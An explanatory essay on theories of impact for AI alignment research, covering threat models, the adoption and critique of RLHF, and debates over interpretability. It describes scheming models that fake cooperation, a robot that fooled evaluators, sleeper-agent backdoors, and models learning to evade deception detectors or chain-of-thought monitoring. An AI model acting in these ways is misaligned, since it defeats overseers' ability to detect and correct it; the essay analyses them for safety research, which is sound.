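# Theories of Impact for Technical AI Alignment Research

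## What a theory of impact contains

Technical AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Many researchers entered the field because they believe that a highly capable system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A theory of impact (often called a "theory of change") is an account of how a particular line of research would make such a catastrophe less likely. It covers which danger the research addresses, what would have to go right, and who would have to act on the results.

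A theory of impact usually concerns an agenda, meaning a research programme with a shared method or goal. Alignment has dozens of agendas, and nobody can rank them by outcomes the way a hospital ranks treatments by patient survival. The catastrophe that researchers want to prevent has not happened, and they mostly work on today's models while worrying about stronger successors. They can measure progress on today's models, but they have to argue that it will matter for later ones.

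### Origins of the practice

The practice of writing the argument down comes from the evaluation of social programmes. The first use of "theory of change" is hard to trace, according to the Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins*, but the American evaluation scholar Carol Weiss popularised the term in 1995 in a volume on evaluating anti-poverty schemes. Designers of those schemes rarely explained how the money was supposed to produce the result, so evaluators were unsure what to look for.

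Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* uses a job-training course for disadvantaged young people as its example. For the course to work, they have to hear of it, sign up and keep attending, and the trainers have to teach well. Afterwards there must be jobs with adequate pay, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay. Any of these "micro-steps", as Weiss called them, can fail, which she thought helped to explain why even the best such courses raised participants' employment rate by only 5 to 10 percent. The course also assumes that these young people lack work because they lack skills and good habits. If the real cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, excellent teaching will not help much. Weiss wanted evaluators to find out which assumption failed, and where.

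The method spread to foundations, governments and the United Nations. Many donors in international development now demand an explicit and credible theory of change before they fund a project, as Cieslik and Leeuwis note in a chapter.

Writers on AI had taken up the language of theories of impact by 2020, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a two-stage model in *AI Governance*, an essay on the policy side of the problem. Research first produces assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insight or credible experts. Later, somebody such as an AI researcher, a general or a head of state makes an important decision. The research has had an impact if the assets helped that person decide well.

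Technical researchers also started from the disaster itself. In February 2021 Rohin Shah, who had recently joined the AI company DeepMind, gave an online talk on how to choose alignment research. The announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), defines a threat model as a story of how the world gets from today to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent ruin. Shah proposed judging a piece of research by how much less likely it makes that story.

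### The links of the chain

Put the two traditions together and a complete theory of impact for an alignment agenda has six links. Authors divide the chain differently, but most of their questions fall under one of these:

1. Threat model: AI could really cause a catastrophe in the way that the agenda addresses.
2. Result: the research yields something that would help against it.
3. Capability: the result still works on systems powerful enough to be dangerous.
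4. Time: the result is ready before those systems are in use.
5. Adoption: the people who train, deploy or regulate AI systems act on it.
6. Counterfactual difference: the same thing would not have happened anyway.

Each link is a success condition, something that must be true for the agenda's results to reduce risk. Because all the conditions must hold, some analysts assign each one a probability and multiply the probabilities.

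A failure mode is any way a system or a safety technique goes wrong, such as a chatbot inventing a court case. A threat model also describes how the failure leads to a catastrophe. A common threat model involves scheming, in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The system behaves well in tests, its developers give it more access and responsibility, and it acts on its real goals once they can no longer stop it.

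In the slides for the 2021 talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into a development model (how people come to build the powerful system) and a risk model (how that system leads to disaster). The field's older story had only a risk model, about a "utility maximizer", an agent that pursues one goal to the utmost and so seeks power, resources and its own survival. Researchers could think of remedies, such as an agent that optimises only mildly, but without a development model they couldn't tell whether these would fit any system that a company will build. With language models, plenty of people could see how to build one, but Shah saw no worked-out account of how it would lead to catastrophe, so there was nothing definite to fix.

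Shah's own candidate threat model combined the two parts. In it, developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until the networks acquire general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Several remedies follow, including checking which concepts the network has learned and deliberately searching for situations in which it misbehaves. Shah still conceded that the field had no compelling threat models yet. Even a plausible threat model can mislead, because it may be wrong at exactly the step that the research addresses, or there may be so many other ways for disaster to happen that preventing one hardly changes the total risk.

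For the second link, researchers need a way to tell whether they are making progress, and they cannot test their work on the catastrophe itself. They use a proxy task, an objective task that can be tested today, and treat progress on it as a sign of progress towards a larger goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a team at Google DeepMind, calls the larger goal a "North Star". A good score on a badly chosen proxy is very weak evidence of progress towards that goal.

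The capability and time links are in tension. Experiments on current models can be so specific that their findings do not carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, while theory can be so general that it connects to real systems too late. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* treats choosing a direction between these two errors as the central problem of planning alignment research, and adds that people disagree about where the errors lie because they hold different views of the risk. Time may also run short suddenly. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* raises the worry that if companies can use AI labour to speed up their work on more capable systems while safety research still waits on slow humans, safety research will fall behind unless somebody restrains frontier development.

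The adoption chain is the series of steps from a research result to its use by those who train, deploy or regulate AI systems: an engineer has to hear of the method, a manager has to accept the time and money it takes, and perhaps a regulator has to ask for it. Safety cases can create demand for some results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given context, so a company that must write one before release will want research that supplies the evidence.

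The last link concerns counterfactual impact, the difference the work makes compared with what would have happened without it. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, applies a rough test of this to his own plans. *How I select alignment research projects* advises joining a group that has already made progress on the identical problem, or moving to something else, though Perez thinks two groups rarely work on quite the same problem. Counterfactual impact can also be negative. Safety research has a capability externality to the extent that it also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. A method that makes models both more obedient and more profitable, for example, may bring dangerous systems closer.

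### An invented agenda

Suppose a group sets out to build a lie detector for language models. Its threat model is scheming, in which a model reassures its testers and pursues other ends after release. Within three years the group has a program that reads a model's internal signals, catches 95 percent of the lies in a test set and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of honest answers. Other laboratories replicate the finding. The science is sound, but any one of five problems could still leave the risk about where it was. First, the researchers told the model to tell the lies in the test set, and a stronger model that deceives on its own account may not produce the same signals. Second, adapting the detector to each new generation of models may take 18 months, and companies may release new generations faster than that. Third, a company that uses the detector on a service giving 10 million answers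 a day would get about 100,000 false alarms daily and might switch it off. Fourth, a company that keeps the detector might have been only weeks away from switching on an equivalent tool built by its own engineers. Fifth, the catastrophe might involve no lying at all, if a small group of people uses perfectly obedient AI to seize power.

### Direct and indirect routes

The lie detector would have had a direct impact, by making an AI system safer. Research can also have an indirect impact, such as by producing evidence that changes decisions or tools that speed up other research. If the group had shown its detector detecting a lie by a well-known model, and the demonstration had persuaded a government to require tests before release, the impact would have been indirect, and the detector itself might never have been used in practice.

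The indirect share of the value is a matter of judgement. Dafoe contrasted a "product model", which values research for its written answers, with a "field building" model, which also counts the people it trains and the expertise and standing they gain. He estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. That is one expert's estimate for a field that mostly produces advice, so it transfers poorly to an agenda that aims to produce a working safety technique.

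### Five agendas in brief

Five kinds of research come up most often in arguments about impact.

- Interpretability tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, whose workings are otherwise a black box even to its developers.
- Debate sets two AI systems to argue in front of a judge, possibly a human. The hope is that between evenly matched debaters the true side is easier to argue, so that the judge can reward true answers to questions too hard to settle alone.
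- AI control designs monitoring, restrictions and human checks that should prevent a catastrophe even if the model is scheming and tries to get around them.
- Alignment evaluations test how a trained model tends to behave, for instance whether it deceives people or seeks power. They differ from capability evaluations, which the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* describes as tools to check whether a model has a certain ability.
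- Theoretical alignment research looks for training methods that would hold up in principle. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, rejects an algorithm as soon as its researchers can see any plausible story of how it breaks down. They can discard many ideas on paper this way, and they accept that they may miss methods which exploit the structure of real systems.

These agendas differ in which links matter most. The capability link is central to debate, which is meant for systems more capable than their judges. Control is a plan for the period when models are dangerous but people can still contain them, so its timing is tight. An evaluation does not change the model, so its effect depends on somebody acting on the result. Interpretability is harder to place. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an overview he has since labelled extremely out of date, Nanda classed it among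 "robustly good" approaches, which rest on many rough arguments rather than one specific story of disaster. Such an agenda can have several theories of impact at once.

### Choosing and comparing research

Researchers can use the chain in either direction. Backchaining means choosing research by reasoning backwards from a threat model or a desired outcome. Forward-chaining means starting from problems that can be studied now and following up on what one learns. Perez calls these "top down" and "bottom up" and has done both. He used backchaining in a project with colleagues on "sleeper agents", which tested whether standard safety training removes hidden bad behaviour from a language model (in some cases it did not). The design came partly from a week that his colleague Evan Hubinger spent thinking about which failures would be worth demonstrating. Perez used forward-chaining in a small project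 on situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of such things as whether it is being tested. He thought of a question to ask a model, tried it, saw something interesting and carried on, knowing only in broad terms why other people cared about the topic.

He finds forward-chaining most productive just after a new generation of models appears, when easy experiments are plentiful. He thinks it suits junior researchers badly unless a mentor supplies the direction. He leans towards backchaining because, once models can do serious harm, some problems have to be solved before others.

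Anyone allocating a budget can use the chain to ask the same questions about very different projects. The *Threat Model Literature Review* assessed published catastrophe scenarios to help generate and prioritise alignment projects. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of agendas, has a field headed "Theory of Change". According to its entry for pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems, researchers who apply their skills to such problems will quickly develop tools for monitoring and control, which will help to detect things like hidden goals. The entry includes a threat, a result and a claim about speed, but leaves out which companies would adopt the tools and whether they would have built them anyway.

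People who want funding also write statements of this kind. Dafoe pointed out that grant incentives encourage researchers to tell a compelling and concrete story about the value of their work, which favours agendas with a neat product at the end. Some researchers doubt that the exercise suits the most important work. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to supply a theory of change in advance. But Weiss's experience with social programmes supports the exercise. Staff there had usually worked from training and intuition, and some of the developers she worked with found writing down their assumptions as useful as the evaluation's results.

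## The adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most alignment agendas have never reached the point of adoption, so their theories of impact remain forecasts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a rare exception. Safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, OpenAI used it in a commercial product in January 2022, and ChatGPT brought it to the general public later that year. People in the field still disagree about whether its adoption made a catastrophe less likely.

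### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a formula assigns to the system's behaviour. A game with a score comes with a formula, but it is unclear how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a rough formula often produces a system that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human comparisons, in a loop:

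1. The system acts in a video game or a simulator, and the software picks out pairs of clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices.
4. The system trains to earn as much reward as possible from the reward model, and clips of its new behaviour go back to the person.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

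exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

With totals of 2 for A and 1 for B, for example, the person is predicted to choose A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as they can. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The person has to judge less than 1 percent of what the system does. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, reports that a reward formula the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip.

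The researchers also reported a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. They fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped evaluators judge depth. The fix worked because people could see what had gone wrong once they had a better view. Much of the later argument about RLHF concerns systems whose mistakes evaluators cannot expose this way.

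### The impact its inventors expected

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues traced recent worries about misaligned AI to the difficulty of writing down what people want. They thought that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing those worries. In the long run, they wanted learning from preferences to be as easy as learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve complex human values.

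Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, gave a longer account of why he had worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible strategy for alignment was for people to evaluate an AI's actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble, and perhaps to fail completely, because the consequences of an action can be hard to evaluate and a scheming system might do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. His proposed remedies included iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge work they could not judge alone. But any such remedy also has to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical. They therefore took no interest in the deeper problems, and RLHF was meant to remove the practical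 objection.

In Christiano's account, much of RLHF's impact would be indirect. RLHF would show that learning from human judgement was practical, people would use it, its failures would become visible in real systems, and researchers would then work on the harder methods. RLHF could succeed completely as a product and still fall short of its intended impact if the harder methods arrived too late or did not work.

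Christiano had considered a first project with simulated feedback, which would have shown that a system could learn from a practical number of judgements. His manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling to an audience.

### From the paper to ChatGPT

Applying RLHF to language models took about 2.5 times as long as Christiano had planned. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and wanted to move on from RLHF to debate. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and a follow-up paper refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to products, an effort that Ryan Lowe came to lead.

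Reinforcement learning from human feedback was clearly useful to OpenAI's customers. GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The new model, InstructGPT, replied in one sentence that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

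*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. They then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Christiano and colleagues had used a similar method in 2017, with people comparing video clips instead of text.

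Contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When an answer was supposed to use only information from the user, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It was also about a quarter less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no less biased.

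In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for software developers who used its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. When the company launched ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection, such as having trainers write both sides of a conversation (OpenAI, 2022). The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after launch.

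### Why developers took it up

RLHF was cheap. In the 2017 work on video games, a day of computing cost about $25, and the human labels cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. For language models, RLHF added little to the expense of the original training. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a quadrillion operations a second. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of these, and the RLHF run on the full-size model took 60, or about 1.6 percent as many.

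The method also fitted the way OpenAI already worked. It adds a final training stage to a finished model, so nobody had to redesign the model or repeat the expensive pretraining. The company could use requests that its customers had already sent. Members of the research team put the method into production themselves, so no handover between organisations was needed.

One obstacle was the alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up to make a model better aligned. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing some pretraining back in. They considered a low tax important for adoption, because a high one gives people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models.

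Commercial value was probably the deciding factor in RLHF's adoption. A cheap method that fitted the company's process but made the product less attractive would be unlikely to have become the default. The contractors who judged whether a model did what users wanted were also estimating whether users would like it, so the same measurement served as both the safety result and the selling point.

Few other agendas have that advantage. Suppose a safety team builds a monitor that checks every answer for signs of scheming and adds 5 percent to the cost of running the model. RLHF adds cost mainly in training, but the monitor costs money on every answer. A company that spends $1 billion a year on answering users would pay $50 million a year for it, and customers would notice no improvement, even though the monitor might be worth far more than that to the world.

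A theory of impact for such a monitor must cover who will make the company pay for it. A regulator could require it, or the company could adopt a rule against releasing a model without a safety case that the monitor helps to support. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but will not come without regulation, according to Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Researchers can also reduce the cost that a regulator or company rule would have to impose. They could make the monitor cheap enough to run on a sample of answers, design it to catch ordinary errors that customers complain about, or write code that the company's engineers can install without rebuilding their system. Any of these might take more work than the original research, and someone has to plan and pay for it.

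### The dispute over its commercial effects

The main objection to RLHF concerns its capability externality, and it is based on the same features that made RLHF attractive to companies. Some of the evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues themselves, who reported that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They concluded that, for their customers, it was a better investment at the time than training larger models.

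Christiano and one critic of his post debated the size of this externality at length. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that ordinary people could talk to ChatGPT directly and that the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that a model trained simply to imitate good conversations would have caused a similar stir.

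Both sides looked for a comparison that would isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had sold two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and had trained only the second against a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which the second was modestly better. Commenters pointed out that the two might also differ in their training data. The first model had itself learned from human feedback, by imitating the answers that reviewers rated highest, so the comparison probably understates the total effect of human feedback. The critic preferred the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose aggressive replies made it look commercially unviable. But the claim that Microsoft had built it without RLHF was a guess, and another commenter thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

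The two were closer on the total than their first messages suggested. The critic put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because money drawn in by ChatGPT goes more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI over the whole period had brought AGI closer by a few days. All these numbers are guesses, and they leave out the critic's greater worry that more companies would enter the race and that regulating them would become harder.

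### The counterfactual argument

Christiano's main defence was that RLHF was becoming more valuable commercially, so somebody would have developed it anyway. He thought that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was motivated by safety, and that no laboratory without ties to the original researchers had built its own RLHF system at the time.

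Another commenter challenged the defence, arguing that the safety researchers' work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most scientific work has its effect by making things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

Christiano is right that the dilemma is too simple, but his defence limits the credit as well as the blame. If a rival would have built RLHF two years later, the safety researchers brought its commercial benefits forward by two years and gained a two-year head start on the harder problems. The value of their work then depends heavily on how they used the head start. Christiano had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up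 work did not do well even on the full GPT-3. He acknowledged that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suit smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, and it is an objection to the time link of his own theory.

Christiano also argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated what AI systems could do, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later, when they found out. He expects most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he thought the delay would help little. One commenter objected that people could also use the delay to decide against rushing ahead afterwards. Christiano's argument assumes that they would rush ahead.

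### What human judges miss

Other critics dispute the result link. They say that RLHF removes behaviour that looks bad to a human judge but leaves bad behaviour that looks fine, so developers lose the warning signs and stop looking for a deeper solution. The robot hand in front of the camera was an early example. ChatGPT had milder ones at its launch. OpenAI acknowledged that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, which were hard to fix partly because the reinforcement learning stage had no source of truth. The model was also wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

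Christiano again argues from a counterfactual. He thinks that without RLHF, companies would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. Researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them on the judgements of deliberately weak evaluators and have stronger ones check the results, which gives them realistic cases of a system misleading its overseers. This is a good answer for researchers who look for such cases, but it applies less to a company that sees no complaints and has a product to release.

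Hardly anyone defends simple RLHF as sufficient for systems much more capable than people. Leike, while preparing to co-lead a new OpenAI team on that problem, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues did not think it would scale. The reward model learns from people's choices, which stop being informative when people cannot tell which answer is better. Researchers disagree about when this becomes fatal and whether improved versions of RLHF can overcome it. Christiano noted that almost all the arguments for failure apply only above human level, and that nobody knows how far above. He regarded it as an open empirical question whether systems will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He conceded that if the whole approach cannot work, most of RLHF's supposed benefits were never real, which is a powerful argument against it.

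By 2026 some of the researchers in Transformer's article had become more optimistic, partly because language models seem to learn much about complex human goals from the human text they train on, before any feedback begins. This undercuts part of the 2017 theory, in which Christiano and colleagues saw RLHF as a way to communicate those goals. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, says that after training on text, models understand human values "fairly innately". Research designed to provoke bad behaviour has nevertheless found blackmail, deception and cheating. The article covers alignment work in general, so neither the good behaviour nor the bad is clear evidence of how well RLHF works.

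Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, says alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Researchers have made some progress on the methods Christiano hoped RLHF would prepare for. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that basic techniques for helping people oversee stronger models have worked better than he expected, though less effort has gone into them than he had hoped. He expects a lot to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability.

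## Nineteen proposed routes to impact for interpretability, and the case against them

Christiano had a fairly specific plan for how RLHF would reduce risk, whereas interpretability researchers have had many plans. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability research would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Nanda was then a researcher at Anthropic but stressed that the opinions were his own. He wrote the post in one to three hours and warned that some of the categories overlapped.

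He was mainly thinking of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its parts. Researchers look for features, which are things the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or flattery in a text. They also look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a step of the computation.

### What each route needs

Nanda had a small discussion group quickly rate each route out of ten. The table sorts the routes by the main assumption each depends on, with the group's ranking in brackets.

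| What must be true | Routes to impact |
|---|---|
| Understanding a model tells researchers something useful that testing its behaviour does not | Speeding up other alignment research (1); predicting what future systems will be like (7); forecasting sudden jumps in ability (11); a field that understands failures better (14); understanding as a good in itself (15) |
| A tool can find misalignment in a particular model, and the developer acts on it | Checking a finished model for deception (2); auditing a finished model in general (3); stepping in when a model goes wrong during training (6); abandoning bad training runs early (10) |
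| The tool keeps working when developers train the model on its results | Checks inside schemes where AI helps people to oversee AI (5); human feedback on a model's reasons as well as its actions (8); a penalty in training for bad internal signs (13) |
| Other people believe the findings and change what they do | Evidence for or against threat models (4); a norm of inspecting models before release (12); a field that notices how little it understands (16); better regulation (18); trust between rival developers (19) |
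| Somebody can interpret very advanced systems in detail | AI systems that interpret other AI systems (9); "microscope AI" (17) |

Microscope AI means training a system to do a complex task, working out how the system does it, and then having people do the task themselves, so that nobody has to release an AI agent. Interpretability could also provide evidence about threat models. A real example of a model that seemed aligned but was deceptive might persuade sceptics to work on the problem or help companies agree on a slowdown. A twentieth entry on the list, which the group did not rate, would use the length of the shortest explanation of a model's behaviour as a training signal, to help get the model to report what it knows.

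The top-rated route, speeding up other alignment research, is also one of the least demanding, because researchers who can see why a model gave a bad answer learn more from each experiment even if they understand only a little of the model. The routes that depend on persuading outsiders mostly received low ratings, apart from evidence about threat models. The disagreement behind the ratings is more informative than the ratings themselves, which Nanda called off-the-cuff and asked readers not to take seriously.

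### Auditing a model or training against the tool

The most controversial of the highly rated routes was auditing, in which a company trains a model, inspects its internals for signs of misalignment and releases it only if it passes. Nanda was much keener on auditing than others in the group, who preferred to use interpretability tools during training. In the simplest version, the model gets a lower score whenever a tool finds signs of deception.

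Nanda worried that using an interpretability tool in training would break it. Training changes a network in whatever way raises its score. If the score depends on a deception detector, the network can raise it by becoming honest or by representing its deception in a form the detector misses. A model that developers audit only after training never gets feedback on how it represents its thoughts. Nanda compared this to sophisticated aliens reading his mind, since he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss. One commenter thought he had the analogy backwards, because human inspectors would be more like a group of five-year-olds to a powerful AI.

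Those who preferred training against the tool answered Nanda's worry by arguing that a model would probably have to be a clumsy deceiver before it became a sophisticated one that might fool the tool. The tool would catch the clumsy deception, and training would then steer the model away from deceiving before it became good at it.

Rohin Shah also preferred training, and he started from the two possible results of an audit. If the model is safe, it would have been safe without the audit. If it is dangerous, the company holds it back, and then another company that uses the same approach, but lacks the tools or the care, releases a dangerous model of its own. So the audit has to buy time for everyone, and that requires three things:

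1. People were uncertain about the risk beforehand.
2. The audit produces evidence that convinces most of them.
3. The time gained makes the difference, for example because alignment research catches up.

A tool used in training only has to get rid of deception that would otherwise have been there.

Shah added that the probabilities of the conditions matter as well as their number. If a company's next model would be deceptive, and each of the three conditions has an even chance of holding given the ones before it, the audit prevents the disaster one time in eight. A training tool that removes the deception 30 percent of the time is better than the audit, but one that stops working during training 95 percent of the time is worse. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how well tools survive training, which was Nanda's original question.

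Others pointed out possible benefits of an audit that Shah's argument had left out. A company with a long lead could have time to try again after a failed audit. It could also warn its rivals that a certain way of training kept producing unsafe models. Charlie Steiner replied to Shah that trying again helps only if the company understands what went wrong, since otherwise it will probably repeat the mistake.

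In March 2023, a year after his comment, Shah wrote that he had undersold audits. If rivals know that a company inspects its models thoroughly, they may worry less that it will release something risky, so they may feel less pressure to race. He had no strong view on how large this effect was. But it gives some value to auditing a model that turns out to be fine, which his original argument had treated as worthless. The effect is also close to trust between rival developers, the route that the discussion group had ranked last.

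### Segerie's critique

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) began as a reply to Nanda's list and became a critique of the whole agenda. Segerie taught courses on AI safety and thought he had steered too many students into interpretability. He admitted that he had deliberately overstated some claims to start a discussion.

Segerie's broadest complaint was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He argued that people checked language models for bad behaviour by talking to them, and that interpretability had not helped anyone find the jailbreaks that make GPT models ignore their rules. Nanda's example of better prediction was that models suddenly learn during training to continue repeated patterns. Segerie thought that ordinary performance tests had revealed this jump, and interpretability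 had only shown which parts of the network appeared at the same time. In the appendix to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he went through Nanda's routes one by one and often gave the same verdict, "Not the most direct way." On norms and regulation, for example, he cited a paper with 50 statements about what AI companies should do, none of which mentioned interpretability.

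Segerie also thought that one agenda could not serve so many aims well, and that someone who wants more coordination, for instance, should work on that directly. Shah replied that the breadth was part of the point. He personally regarded interpretability at Google DeepMind as a bet on new tools that other safety methods could use. With such tools, one AI system in a debate could challenge the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. After an alarming incident, investigators might find out whether a model had been deceptive or had just not known something important. Shah did not try to work backwards from these uses to particular projects, because he thought it would be very hard to predict what several more years of research would make possible.

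Segerie also complained that nobody had described what success would look like. Researchers might translate a whole model into readable code, but he thought that such a version of GPT-4 would be easy to improve and therefore dangerous. Microscope AI, which means learning about the world by studying a model's internals, had taught people almost nothing new. Go players learn from watching Go programs play, without interpreting their internals. He had more hope for finding the part of a network that represents its goal and replacing the goal. He also liked training in which researchers disturb a model's internal signals to provoke bad behaviour and then train the behaviour away.

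Finally, interpretability might do harm. A better understanding of networks could help companies build more capable ones, useful findings might be too dangerous to publish, and weak findings could make people feel safer than they were. Shah answered that the first worry applies to any technique for building aligned models, as does the worry that a model will learn to trick the tools. He thought the post should have been called an argument against almost every theory of impact of alignment. Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance work, and he had chosen interpretability as a narrower target.

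That makes opportunity cost central to his case. At ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Richard Ngo rejected this way of judging new science, but agreed that the field probably overemphasised interpretability among junior researchers. Someone who had helped to run ARENA replied that its projects were mainly meant to teach engineering skills. He had himself chosen interpretability over a career in finance, and had never been very interested in other alignment research. If many newcomers are like him, discouraging them from interpretability would reduce the number of safety researchers without adding many people to governance.

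### Can an audit find deception?

In September 2023, Segerie held a public discussion with a researcher from the safety organisation Apollo Research, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability*. When the host suggested that he begin with his strongest argument, Segerie chose the claim that auditing for deception is out of reach.

Nanda had described detecting deception as a much lower bar than auditing a model completely. He thought researchers might manage it just by looking at random parts of a network and identifying what they do. Segerie did not see how that would help. His example was a well-known study of how GPT-2, a small and early language model, chooses between the names Mary and John when it completes a sentence. He reckoned that it would take a three-hour video to explain the circuit and the method properly, and he saw no obvious connection between the result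 and deception. He also cited Evan Hubinger, who had described eight levels of progress in interpretability and thought that only the top two would help against deceptive models. Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

His best argument also came from Hubinger. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan to do so, and may only have learned that doing what the overseer wants is a good way to gain influence. An inspector who searched the model for a plot would find nothing, but the model could still turn on people when the chance came.

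This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an audit to prove that a model is safe, but less of one for Nanda's modest version, in which researchers sometimes detect deception. An audit that caught one deceptive model in five would be useful, as long as nobody treated a model as safe because it passed.

Segerie preferred to read what models write. Most advanced models work through hard problems in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. He gave about a 60 percent chance that the first AI systems able to take over would have to do much of their planning this way. Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis, gave it 20 percent. If the hypothesis is right, developers can monitor the text and avoid training methods that make it harder to read.

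In reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Hubinger said he thought methods that don't use interpretability were even harder. A model does not have to write down its deception legibly, and if it did and developers punished it for doing so, it might learn to hide the deception better. Interpretability might let developers select for the kinds of thinking they want, but if they do that by training, they run into Nanda's worry again. Hubinger's reply therefore weakens the case for Segerie's alternative more than it strengthens the case for interpretability.

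### Can researchers list every feature?

Another hope, known as enumerative safety, is that researchers could list every feature in a model and check the list for anything dangerous. Segerie thought this plan was doomed, mainly because danger is not a property of single features. If part of an image model responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. A model's ability to tell whether it is being tested might depend on knowing the date, the place and what the user wants, and developers cannot remove that knowledge without making the model less useful. A system could even be deceptive without having any deceptive parts.

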